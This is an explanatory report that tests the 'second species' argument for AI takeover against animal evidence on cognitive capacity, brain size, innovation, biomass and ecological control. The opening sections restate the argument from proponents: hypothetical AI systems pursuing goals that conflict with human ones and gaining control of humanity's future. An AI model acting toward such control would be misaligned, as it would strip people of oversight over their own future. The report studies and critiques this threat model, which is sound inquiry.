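# Cognitive Capacity and Ecological Dominance: The Animal Evidence and What It Means for AI Takeover Arguments

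## The argument from human dominance and the question it raises for biology

The second species argument is a common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity as a whole. Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees, which have no comparable say over humans. Proponents attribute this to human intelligence and infer that AI systems more intelligent than humans could come to decide what happens to humanity. An outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes is called AI takeover.

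The inference assumes that, among living things in general, the more intelligent party tends to end up in charge. Biologists have rarely tested this claim in those words, but they have spent decades recording which animals settle in new places, which die out and which displace competitors. For birds and mammals especially, they have compared those outcomes with the animals' brains and behaviour. Whether their findings are relevant to AI depends on what exactly the claim is.

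### The argument in its proponents' words

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison early on to answer people who thought they could always pull the plug on a dangerous machine. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a 2014 interview published by Oxford University Press, he asked why the other great apes do not simply bash human skulls in when humans encroach on their territory, and whether they would stand a much better chance if every human had a small off-switch at the back of the neck. In a TED talk the next year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", according to Amara's transcript. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this far better.

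In the same talk, Bostrom also noted that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of captive apes depends more on what humans do than on what apes do. Strength therefore cannot explain human dominance. He thought the mental difference behind it was small, which would mean that a modest lead in intelligence can produce an enormous lead in power. Only about 250,000 generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, too few in his view for complicated new machinery to evolve. He said "relatively minor changes" in the mind accounted for everything from the broken-off branch to the intercontinental missile.

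Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known animal example, the gorilla, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted by the AI researcher Scott Emmons, Russell writes that human control over other species is "a result of our intelligence", which is why the thought of something more intelligent makes people queasy. He says the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and asks how gorillas feel about it now. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans "can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

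The name "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can. He credits Russell's gorilla problem in a footnote and adds that intelligence gives humans more control over the world than any other species has by letting them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Ngo expects AI systems to eventually do better at the same tasks. If they do not want to obey, humanity might be left as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His argument has four steps: people build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals conflict with human ones, and the systems gain control of humanity's future. He claims there is a significant chance of all this happening without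 a concerted effort to prevent it, but grants that the evolution of human intelligence is an imperfect guide to AI.

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened a series of essays on AI and "otherness" by reducing the argument to a single premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is that this is scary. He called this "very far from airtight logic", but he still uses it when he has only two sentences to make the case, saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. When he has more time, he adds that if superintelligent systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, nobody will be able to stop them.

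Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has since brought the comparison to a much larger audience. In a 2025 podcast interview excerpted in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like without being the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". In June 2026 he was a guest on the podcast of the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote up the conversation in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026). Hinton asked him how many cases he knew in which "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". Kantrowitz answered "Zero", according to the newsletter article *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Hinton himself had named one the year before, when he called a mother controlled by her baby the only such model we have (Fortune, 2025). He concluded that developers should try to make AI care for people as a mother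 does.

Even if the answer to Hinton's question were "zero", and no less intelligent party controlled a more intelligent one, it would not follow that the more intelligent party is in control. It may be that neither controls the other, which is usually the case between two species picked at random.

Not everyone accepts the word "species" either. When Hinton told a New York audience in May 2026 that AI companies were creating beings, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are "interactive fiction", as Lichtenberg reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026). Their dispute is mainly about inner experience, and a system could in principle gain control over people without having any.

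### The general claim inside it

The research group AI Impacts keeps a wiki of arguments about AI risk. Its *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument in numbered steps ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Slightly rearranged, the argument has three premises.

1. Humans dominate other animals: where the two want different things, over the use of land for instance, humans tend to get their way.
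2. The reason is that humans have greater cognitive capacity.
3. AI systems will come to have greater cognitive capacity than humans.

Conclusion: humans will lose control over the future.

Cognitive capacity here means how well an animal or a system learns, solves new problems and plans. Control means the power to decide what happens to another species or group, even against its interests.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The second premise explains one case, and that explanation may not apply to others. A reader could accept that humans overtook the apes by being cleverer and still doubt that anything cleverer than humans would overtake humans. The argument also needs the general claim that superior cognitive capacity reliably wins control, which is only implicit in the word "therefore" on the AI Impacts page.

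Some versions of the argument start from power, and so appear not to need the general claim that intelligence brings it. Carlsmith's premise already describes the AI systems as "more powerful than humans". Similarly, in a 2023 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, published as *AI Regulation*, Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. That difficulty is clear without biology, but these versions still need a reason to expect that more intelligent machines will be more powerful, and the reason given is usually the human example. Ngo relies on the general claim less than the others do, because he names coordination and technology as the means by which human intelligence turned into control. This report later tests each premise against the animal evidence.

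### Elephants and gnats

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, raised the objection that makes this a question for biology. Grace (2022) observed in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that species exist with all levels of intelligence, and that elephants "have not in any sense won over gnats" and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. She argued that intelligence is one of many advantages that help in gaining power, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy, and she knew of no reason to expect a lead in intelligence to beat a lead in everything else. She also doubted that individual intelligence explains human success, and pointed instead to the knowledge that people share and accumulate over generations. She ended the essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she could not see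 how anyone came to think it overwhelmingly likely.

A LessWrong post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, makes a similar point with better-matched animals. Because humans and chimpanzees are only one example, its author, who admits to being no expert, looked for others. Chimpanzees share their range with leopards and lions and are presumably more intelligent, yet they do not reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and the cats kill them fairly often. The author knew of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area dominates it or is even safe there.

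The example of chimpanzees and leopards is stronger than that of elephants and gnats. The argument's first premise is about contests, and elephants and gnats hardly compete because they want almost none of the same things. Chimpanzees and leopards do come into conflict, but killing an individual chimpanzee is far from determining what happens to the species.

How much such examples weaken the argument depends on what "reliably" means. If it means that the more intelligent species always gains control, the gnats refute it, but few people would defend so strong a claim. A more plausible claim is statistical, that more intelligent species tend to gain more control than otherwise similar ones. A few examples can't settle this, because elephants and gnats count against it while humans and gorillas count for it. The LessWrong author guessed instead that there might be a threshold, below which cognitive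 capacity gives a species little control and above which it gives a great deal. Animal data can test the statistical claim directly but provide much less evidence about a threshold, since humans would be the only living species above it.

### How biologists can test it

Biologists can't randomly assign bigger brains to some species and see whether those species do better, so they compare the species that exist. For each of a few dozen or a few hundred species, they record a proxy for cognitive capacity and a measure of success, then test whether the two are correlated. The proxy is often relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller the brain is than expected for an animal of that body size.

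Biologists need a measurable definition of success, and they usually use establishment, where a newly arrived species forms a self-sustaining population, or persistence, where a species avoids extinction. Control over other species is much harder to measure, and few studies attempt it. Sparrows can establish themselves in a new country without controlling what happens to other species, so most of the animal evidence bears only indirectly on the claim about control.

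Counting species can mislead because related species are not independent data points. Suppose a sample contains ten crow species, all of which thrive in towns, and ten quail species, none of which do. Crows have larger brains relative to body size, so all twenty species seem to support the idea that large brains help. But the crows inherited their large brains from a common ancestor, along with strong flight, a broad diet and many other traits, any of which might explain their success in towns. If large brains and the ability to thrive in towns each evolved only once, the sample is closer to one observation than to twenty.

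The biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a remedy in 1985. Researchers take two closely related species and calculate the difference in their relative brain size, x₁ − x₂, and in their success, y₁ − y₂. Whatever both species inherited unchanged from their common ancestor cancels out, leaving only what evolved after they split. The researchers then divide each difference by the square root of the evolutionary time separating the pair, because traits that wander at random drift apart, on average, in proportion to that square root. They repeat these steps for older and older branches, using estimated values for the ancestors. A fully worked-out family tree of n species yields n − 1 of these contrasts, which are independent of one another if the tree is right and the traits wandered roughly at random. If larger brains help, the bigger-brained side of a split should tend to be the more successful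 one across many separate branches.

Many later studies get the same protection from a regression, an equation of the form

success = a + b × (relative brain size) + c × (other traits) + error.

An ordinary regression assumes that the errors for different species are independent. To correct for shared ancestry, researchers let the errors of two species correlate in proportion to their shared evolutionary history. Ten similar crow species then add much less certainty about b, the effect of brain size, than ten distantly related bird species would. Many researchers also estimate from the data how closely relatives resemble one another, and relax the correction where the resemblance is weak.

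By the same reasoning, the human example is weak evidence on its own. Humans dominate gorillas, chimpanzees, elephants and thousands of other species, but statistically these comparisons amount to little more than a single case. The dominant species is the same in all of them, and whatever gave humans their position arose in one lineage.

Correcting for ancestry does not help with traits that repeatedly change along with brains across lineages, such as body size and life history (the schedule on which a species grows, breeds and dies). Elephants have far larger brains than gnats, but they are also billions of times heavier and vastly less numerous. An elephant carries a single calf for nearly two years, while a gnat can go from egg to adult in a few weeks. If a drought killed most of both, the gnats would recover first because they breed faster, whatever their intelligence. Large-brained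 mammals tend to mature late and have few young, so slow breeding can hide a real benefit of brains. The long lives that go with slow breeding could equally make brains look beneficial when they are not.

Researchers therefore control for body size and life history, comparing species that are alike in both. This takes some judgement, because growing a large brain may slow reproduction. If it does, holding reproduction fixed removes part of the brain's effect on a species' chances, and the adjusted figure measures only whether a larger brain helps an animal with a given breeding schedule.

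Even a carefully adjusted correlation can leave cause and effect in doubt, so biologists value natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control put species into new circumstances. The most useful example here is people's long history of releasing birds and mammals on islands and continents where those species had never lived. For many of these releases, someone recorded the species, the place, the number of animals and whether the population lasted. The records include failures, which a map of today's wildlife leaves out. And because the animals arrived with their brains already formed, success in the new place cannot have produced the brains.

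However, the people who released these animals did not choose them at random. They took species they liked or could easily catch, and they released hundreds of some species but only a pair of others. Release size, the number of individuals set free, strongly affects whether a population establishes itself, and a biologist who ignored it could mistake its effect for an effect of the brain.

The results of such comparisons matter to both sides of the argument over AI. If greater cognitive capacity brings an advantage in many separate branches of the animal kingdom, humans begin to look like an extreme case of a general pattern, and critics will need more than individual counterexamples such as elephants and gnats. If it does not, anyone who reasons from human dominance to AI takeover has to explain what else made humans dominant and whether AI systems would have it too.

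## What counts as cognitive capacity in animals and how it is measured

Animal behaviour researchers tend to avoid the word "intelligence" because people use it to compare animals with humans. As Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Beyond Brain Size*, many instead adopt the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the mechanisms by which animals "acquire, process, store, and act ...". This definition covers a bee finding its way back to a flower, but it gives no way to decide which of two species has more cognition. Cognitive capacity is a narrower idea that covers only learning, problem-solving and planning.

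The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that does allow ranking. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition would make animal evidence a poor test of the takeover argument, even though it seems to suit the argument. Control over others helps with almost any goal, so an agent that achieves its goals everywhere is almost by definition good at gaining control. Biologists can test whether intelligence leads to control only if they measure the two separately.

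Cognitive capacity is hard to measure in animals because they may have abilities they rarely show. Nobody has reported wild rooks making or using tools, but rooks in a laboratory did both very well. Biologists mostly rely on four indirect measures: brain size relative to body size, counts of new behaviours in the wild, performance in tests, and counts of neurons. None of them directly measures planning, which Bostrom stressed when he explained why chimpanzees cannot stop humans.

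### Relative brain size

Raw brain mass mostly reflects how big an animal is. The greater adjutant, a stork of about 7.4 kg, had the heaviest brain of the 1,976 bird species in one dataset, at about 34 g, but ranked only about 300th for brain size relative to body size.

To make that allowance, biologists plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass for many species and fit a straight line. The line gives the brain mass to expect at each body mass. A species' relative brain size is its residual, the vertical distance between the species and the line. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives such a line for 2,062 bird species, corrected for shared ancestry. With masses in grams, it is

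log₁₀(expected brain mass) = −1.08 + 0.594 × log₁₀(body mass)

and

relative brain size = log₁₀(actual brain mass) − log₁₀(expected brain mass).

The slope of 0.594 is an exponent, so if one bird weighs twice as much as another, the line predicts that its brain will be 2^0.594 (about 1.5) times as heavy.

Bird A, an invented example, weighs 500 g and has an 8 g brain. The logarithm of 500 is 2.70, so the logarithm of its expected brain mass is −1.08 + 0.594 × 2.70 = 0.52, which corresponds to 3.3 g. The logarithm of 8 is 0.90, so the residual is 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38. The table gives the same calculation for Bird B, an invented bird of similar weight with a lighter brain, and for the real stork.

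| | Body | Actual brain | Expected brain | Relative brain size | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A (invented) | 500 g | 8 g | 3.3 g | +0.38 | 2.4 |
| Bird B (invented) | 450 g | 2.5 g | 3.1 g | −0.10 | 0.8 |
| Greater adjutant | 7,400 g | 34 g | 16.5 g | +0.31 | 2.1 |

The stork's brain is four times as heavy as Bird A's, but Bird A comes out ahead.

The estimated slope varies between analyses. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, got values between about 0.6 and 0.67 for crows and their relatives, depending on which other traits they included. This hardly affects the comparison of birds A and B, because their weights are so close. But raising the slope from 0.594 to 0.66 would shift a comparison between a 5 g bird and a 5 kg bird by nearly 60%. Relative brain size is therefore most reliable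 for comparing animals of similar size.

### Innovation rate

The second measure counts new behaviours instead of measuring the brain. Ornithologists have long published short notes when they see a bird do something odd, such as eating a food that nobody had seen its species eat. In 1997 Louis Lefebvre and colleagues used these notes to compare 17 orders of birds from North America and the British Isles, according to the review *Behavioral flexibility*. They found more reported innovations in orders with larger forebrains for their body size.

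The collection has since grown to more than 4,400 reports. They come from a search of 204 ornithology journals published between 1960 and 2020 for notes that describe a feeding behaviour in words such as "novel", "unusual" or "not noted before". Eating a new food counts as a food innovation, and finding or handling food in a new way counts as a technical innovation, whether or not the food is new.

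People will report more innovations by a garden bird that thousands of them see every day than by an equally inventive bird in a remote forest. Researchers correct for this using the number of papers published on each species. Suppose that species with 50 papers average two innovation reports and species with 500 papers average six. A species with four reports from 50 papers then scores above average, and one with five reports from 500 papers scores below average. Many researchers also adjust for range size, migration and urban living, and they leave out owls because nocturnal birds are hard to watch.

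These corrections account for how much people watch a bird, but not for what surprises them. When Corina Logan tried to count innovations in New Caledonian crows, which are known for their tools, many of the supposed innovations turned out to be things the crows do throughout their range, and were new only to the observers. Logan also could not tell whether using a tool in a familiar way should count as another innovation if the crow had made the tool from a different material. Observers may also be more likely to report a clever trick by a crow than by a duck, which would make the count depend partly on the bird's reputation.

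It is also unclear what can be inferred about a species from a count of its innovations. A Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sweet potatoes and separating grain from dirt by throwing the mixture into water, and both habits spread through her group. Logan and colleagues point out that Imo's brain may have been no more innovative than her companions' and she may have been in the right place at the right time.

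Even so, the review *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds* reports that bird species with larger brains for their body size innovate more and use tools more, however researchers correct for body size. Absolute brain size shows no such pattern, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains in very large bodies and rarely innovate. In primates, innovation rises with the size of the cortex whether or not researchers correct for body size.

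Innovation rate and brain size are not correlated in every sample. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* gives a correlation of −0.046, practically zero, between the two among 144 bird species that people introduced outside their native range. This figure does not account for shared ancestry, and people did not choose the species at random, so it does not overturn the broader pattern. But introduced birds are the natural experiment that matters most for the claim about cognitive capacity. If the two measures are unrelated among these birds, evidence that innovative species settle well in new places is weak evidence that large-brained species do, and vice versa.

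### Puzzle boxes and learning tests

Experimenters can compare species that face different problems in the wild by giving them all the same one. In several North American zoos, biologists presented baited steel-mesh puzzle boxes, scaled to body size, to 140 animals from 39 species of carnivore. Forty-nine animals got the food out. They became faster with practice, which suggests that they were learning how the box worked and not just forcing it. Animals from species with larger brains for their body mass succeeded more often, but absolute brain volume did not reliably predict success.

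This is some of the best experimental support for relative brain size as a measure of cognitive capacity, but the dog family does not fit. Bears and dogs have brains of almost the same size relative to their bodies, yet nine of 13 bears opened the box and only six of 25 members of the dog family did. Animals with more dexterous forelimbs and those that worked at the box for longer seemed to do better, though neither result was statistically significant. A puzzle box probably measures dexterity and persistence as well as cognition.

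In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) checked the innovation counts by giving several tasks to 203 birds from 15 species of passerine, the order that contains the songbirds.

- For problem-solving, the birds had to get at food in four ways, for instance by flipping a lid or piercing a cover.
- For self-control, they had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder through its open ends, without pecking at the wall in front of it.
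- For learning, they had to find out which of two colours meant food. A day later the experimenters switched the colours, to see how quickly the birds could reverse what they had learned.

The species that solved the four problems in fewer trials had more recorded technical innovations in the wild and larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms. Shyness and fear of new objects did not explain this. These results are good evidence that technical innovation counts reflect a real ability, even though researchers collect them crudely. Food innovation counts did not correlate with problem-solving, so a total that mixes the two kinds is a worse measure of cognitive capacity than technical innovations alone.

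Self-control and both kinds of learning had no clear relation to innovation, brain size or problem-solving. Audet and colleagues conclude that "behavioural flexibility", a label biologists apply to all of these abilities, is not a single trait. This matters for any claim about "the more intelligent species", because a species could rank high on one test and low on another. However, the study covered only fifteen species, and the margin of error for reversal learning was wide enough to include an effect of relative brain size about as large as its effect on problem-solving.

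Careful tests usually have small samples. Szabó and Exnerová (2026), in *To pull or push?*, compared four passerine species on a lever-pulling task, while brain data exist for thousands of birds. Tests can still correct the impression that brain data give. Emus, ostriches and their relatives have very small brains for their size, and biologists have generally rated their cognitive skills as poor, but *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports that birds of this group can innovate when given a suitable problem.

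### Counting neurons

Brain size is meant to indicate processing capacity, and neurons do the processing, so researchers count neurons. They grind brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei and count them in small samples under a microscope. They then use an antibody that marks neurons to find what share of the nuclei belong to neurons, and scale up the result to estimate the number of neurons in the whole brain.

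The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies between animals. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to the commentary *Bird brains*. Birds have brains about six times as large as those of reptiles with the same body mass, and mammals about eight times. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species, shows that bird and mammal brains also hold more neurons per gram than reptile brains. Brain mass therefore understates how many more neurons birds and mammals have than reptiles, and it makes a crow look much less capable than a monkey with a larger brain.

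Brain size is a better guide within birds. A team counted neurons in 111 species and was able to compare 99 of them with the innovation records. Species with more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that roughly corresponds to the mammalian cortex, had innovated more, even after the team allowed for body mass. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which has less to do with cognition, was a poorer guide. In this sample, absolute and relative brain size together accounted for about 80% of the variation in the number of pallial neurons, so a researcher can make a fair estimate of that number from a bird's brain and body mass.

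*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that dogs have more cortical neurons than carnivores with larger brains, and argues that the absolute number of these neurons largely determines what a species can do. If so, dogs' wild relatives might be expected to do well at the puzzle boxes, but three-quarters of them failed.

### The case against brain size, and the reply

Biologists have disagreed about brain-size comparisons for decades. Healy and Rowe (2007) reviewed studies that correlate brain size with complex behaviour and found substantial problems with the assumptions about what brain size means and with how the data were collected and combined. They called for experiments that manipulate the brain.

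Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selectively bred large-brained and small-brained lines of guppies that differed by about 15% in relative brain size. The lines also differed in how well they learned, which supports a causal link between brain size and learning ability. But Logan and colleagues stress that almost all of the behavioural differences appeared only in certain tests or in one sex.

Ability can also change while brain size stays the same. Mice with the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, do better at certain learning tasks, with no gross change in brain size. Logan and colleagues compare this to machine learning, where more hardware may improve a program but a better algorithm may improve it even more. They would replace broad comparisons of whole brains with studies of particular brain structures and behaviours in closely related species.

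Hooper and colleagues found brain measurements for 1,057 bird species in more than one dataset, and some of them differed widely. In the worst case, the brain sizes of 159 other species fell between the highest and lowest figures for the maroon-bellied parakeet. One dataset gave the body mass of the blue-breasted fairywren as 0.98 g, almost certainly an error for 9.8 g. With the regression line above, that error alone would make the bird's relative brain size look nearly four times too large.

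They then asked what drove the evolution of large brains in 59 species of crows and their relatives. With one measure of environmental variability, species in more changeable environments had larger brains, and migration habits had no significant effect. With another measure, migration habits were significantly linked to brain size and environmental variability was not. The estimated effects and their margins of error changed little between the two analyses, and the difference was mainly in which effect reached statistical significance. This second test also concerns why large brains evolved, not whether they make animals more capable.

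In *Four errors and a fallacy*, Dunbar and Shultz (2023) reply to both groups by name. They blame the contradictions on careless hypotheses, poor proxies and the wrong statistics, not on comparison between species as such. For example, suppose a species needs a large brain to hold a large group together, and a rich diet to feed that brain. Group size is then a cause of the large brain and diet is a condition for it, so it makes no sense to enter both into a regression as rival causes to see which better explains brain size. Dunbar and Shultz want broader comparisons, not the narrower ones that Logan and colleagues favour.

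Their reply supports the comparative method more than the use of brain size as a measure. It doesn't show that species with larger residuals are cleverer, and they criticise sloppy proxies themselves. The empirical evidence is a better defence. The puzzle-box experiments, the comparison of 15 passerine species and the neuron counts all link relative brain size to solving new problems, in different animals and by different methods. None of them comes close to showing that relative brain size is a precise measure, and there is little or no evidence linking it to learning and planning.

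### What a bad measure does to a correlation

An imprecise measure can still reveal a pattern, provided that its errors are random. What random error does is make the pattern look weaker than it is. If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the quantities of interest, then

observed correlation = true correlation × p × s

where p is the correlation between the proxy and real cognitive capacity, and s is the correlation between the recorded outcome and real success. Say that capacity and success truly correlate at 0.5, that p is 0.6 and that s is 0.8. The researcher will see a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. About 30 independent species would be enough to have a good chance (80%) of detecting a correlation of 0.5. To detect one of 0.24 with the same chance takes about 130. A study of a few dozen species that finds no benefit from large brains is thus weak evidence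 that cognitive capacity brings none.

Shared causes can instead produce a correlation where cognition has no effect. For example, large-brained mammals tend to live long. If long life correlates at 0.6 with relative brain size and at 0.5 with a species' chances of persisting, brain size and persistence will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even if the brain contributes nothing to survival. Innovation counts have a similar weakness. Birds that live around people encounter new foods in front of observers who send notes to journals. The same birds may settle easily wherever people release them, simply because they already cope with farms and towns.

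Researchers can adjust for lifespan, research effort or life in towns, but they measure these imperfectly too, and a noisy control removes only part of the false correlation. Adding more species narrows the margin of error but does not remove the bias that remains.

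## What counts as ecological dominance

Ecologists usually call a species dominant when it is among the most common in its habitat. *Understanding different dominance patterns in western Amazonian forests* applies a typical rule, which counts as dominant the most abundant species that together make up half of the total abundance. Common species aren't always the most influential. *Are dominant plant species more susceptible to leaf‐mining insects?* contrasts dominant species with keystone species, which also strongly affect their community but are much less abundant.

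Researchers who study human evolution use the phrase in another sense. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that human ancestors became so "ecologically dominant" that their main danger was other humans rather than predators, hunger or the climate. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, take this to mean that natural selection came more from other members of the species and less from outside it. By their definition, cold viruses and the fast-growing vine kudzu are successful without being dominant. Alexander's theory also complicates the takeover argument, because it makes early dominance a cause of later human intelligence. *Ecological Dominance*, a page from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, defines the term more simply as success in an environment together with "relative control over it".

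The takeover argument is about one party deciding what happens to another, which is narrower than ecological dominance. Splitting ecological dominance into five kinds of success helps show how much the animal evidence bears on that kind of control.

### Five kinds of success

| Kind of success | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | A newly arrived species forms a population that sustains itself | Records of which introductions lasted and which failed |
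| Persistence | A species or lineage avoids extinction | Lists of threatened species, population trends, fossils |
| Abundance | A species has many members or a large total mass | Counts, or number of individuals × average body mass |
| Displacement | One species reduces or removes another from a place or resource by competing with it | Surveys over time, removal experiments |
| Control | One party has the power to decide what happens to another, even against its interests | No standard measure |

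Establishment, persistence and abundance describe how one species is doing. Displacement and control are relations between two parties, which makes them harder to observe.

A survey can document displacement without fully explaining it. *The role of heterogenous environmental conditions in shaping the spatiotemporal distribution* reports that the mosquito *Aedes albopictus* replaced its relative *Aedes aegypti* in part of Panama in less than five years. Both species should tolerate the conditions there, so competition is the most likely reason. Experiments give better evidence of competition. In *Niche partitioning in an assemblage of granivorous rodents*, researchers removed the largest kangaroo rat species from a community, and two smaller kangaroo rat species became more numerous. When the researchers removed all three, four still smaller species of seed-eating rodents increased.

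Species often compete without one displacing the other. The entomologist Robert Denno and colleagues found competition in 76% of 193 pairs of plant-eating insects. But *Niche comparison among two invasive leafminer species and their parasitoid Opius biroi* notes that one species excluded the other on a large scale in only 11% of cases among insects with sucking mouthparts and 3% among chewing insects.

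### What the biomass figures show

Abundance is the easiest kind of success to compare across all of life, but the result depends on whether one counts individuals or weighs them. The world has about 20 million billion ants, or some 2.5 million for every person. By the figures in Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, they contain about 0.012 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, a fifth as much as humanity. Biologists often weigh only the carbon because water content varies so much between organisms, with jellyfish, for example, being about 95% water.

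*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies into the standard estimate of global biomass. Other researchers have since revised parts of the estimate.

| Group | 2018 estimate (gigatonnes of carbon) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | – |
| Bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) | about 78, of which bacteria 70 | 23–31 |
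| Marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans | 1 | – |
| Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders | 0.2 | similar to humans plus livestock |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 0.065 |
| Antarctic krill (a single species) | 0.05 | – |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The later figure for land arthropods comes from *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. The mammal figures come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), which gives live weights of 630 million tonnes for livestock, 390 million for humans and about 60 million for wild mammals. Two-thirds of the wild mammal weight is in the sea. About two-thirds of a mammal's body is water and half of the rest is carbon, so dividing live weight by six gives the mass of carbon.

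Some of these estimates are rough. Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty in their bacterial biomass estimate at a factor of ten. Critics of the wild mammal figure used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) respond that ten species account for about 85% of that mass and that the method implies unreasonably large populations. Even by the critics' estimate, humans weigh about seven times as much as those 158 species combined.

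In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher David Klotz (2026) concludes from the 2018 estimate that, by biomass, general intelligence is one of the least successful strategies in the history of life. But he is comparing one species with whole kingdoms. Humans do extremely well against other single species. The white-tailed deer, which has the largest total biomass of any wild land mammal, adds up to 2.7 million tonnes, less than 1% of the human total. However, Antarctic krill nearly match humans and cattle slightly exceed them, so a species evidently doesn't need much cognitive capacity to become abundant.

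Klotz prefers to measure success by persistence, arguing that people tend to define success by whatever humans are good at. Measured by persistence, horseshoe crabs, whose lineage is 450 million years old, are about 1,500 times as successful as *Homo sapiens*. The ranking of species depends almost entirely on which measure of success one uses.

A species' total mass is also a poor guide to what it does. Land arthropods together weigh more than humans, but Milo (2025) estimates that the movement of human bodies, measured as mass times distance, is about 40 times that of all land arthropods, wild birds and wild land mammals combined.

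### When needs overlap

Species compete only when they need the same thing and there isn't enough of it, as *Effects of the removal or reduction in density of the malaria mosquito* points out. Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*, worked out what this means for a newcomer. In their mathematical model, a few bacteria arriving in an established community can multiply only if

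λ > δ

where λ is the newcomers' growth rate on the nutrients that the residents leave over, and δ is the rate at which their cells disappear, for example because fluid washes them away. Being able to poison the residents does not help at this point. A handful of cells makes too little toxin to hurt anyone, and making it uses up resources. The newcomers first need a private food, one that the residents cannot use. Once they are numerous, the toxin starts to matter.

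The team tested this with strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They supplied sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, and in some trials used residents they had engineered to be unable to digest it.

| | Newcomers without toxin | Newcomers with toxin |
|---|---|---|
| No private food | Newcomers fail | Newcomers fail |
| Private food | Both strains coexist | Newcomers displace residents |

When the researchers added 15 other gut species, which between them could use nearly all the newcomers' foods, the newcomers failed every time.

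Establishment and displacement therefore have different requirements, at least in bacteria. A newcomer can establish itself by living on what no resident uses, and a bird that thrives in a new country may have done the same. Researchers still dispute whether introduced species often displace similar natives by competing with them, according to *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*. Bakkeren and colleagues add that weapons use up resources, so a strain whose neighbours eat different foods may do better to coexist than to attack.

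Grace's example of elephants and gnats is weak evidence about who wins conflicts, because the two hardly compete. But the example is still relevant to control, because a species can have the power to control another without using it. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, yet could not get rid of them even if they wanted to.

Overlapping needs make conflict more likely, but species with different needs can still harm each other. In one removal experiment on American prairie, deer mice increased after researchers took away the voles, although the two seemed to share few resources. Competition is also only one source of conflict. People control cattle because they want to use them. A species can also be harmed or destroyed as a side effect of what another does, as when a dam floods a valley.

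### Control in hard cases

One way to tell whether one party controls another is to ask whether the second party's fate would change accordingly if the first wanted something different. If it wouldn't, the first party may be benefiting from the second, or harming it, without controlling it.

Cattle are successful by most measures. They live on every inhabited continent, are in no danger of extinction, outweigh humans by 420 million tonnes to 390 million, and have displaced wild grazers. But their owners decide where they live, which of them breed and when they die. If people stopped wanting beef and milk, the number of cattle would collapse. Crops are even more abundant, at around 10 gigatonnes of carbon, or about 170 times the mass of humanity.

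Wheat has benefited from farming but does not control it, since farmers who come to prefer maize can plant maize instead. People sometimes joke that wheat domesticated humans, because we clear fields for it, water it and have carried it around the world.

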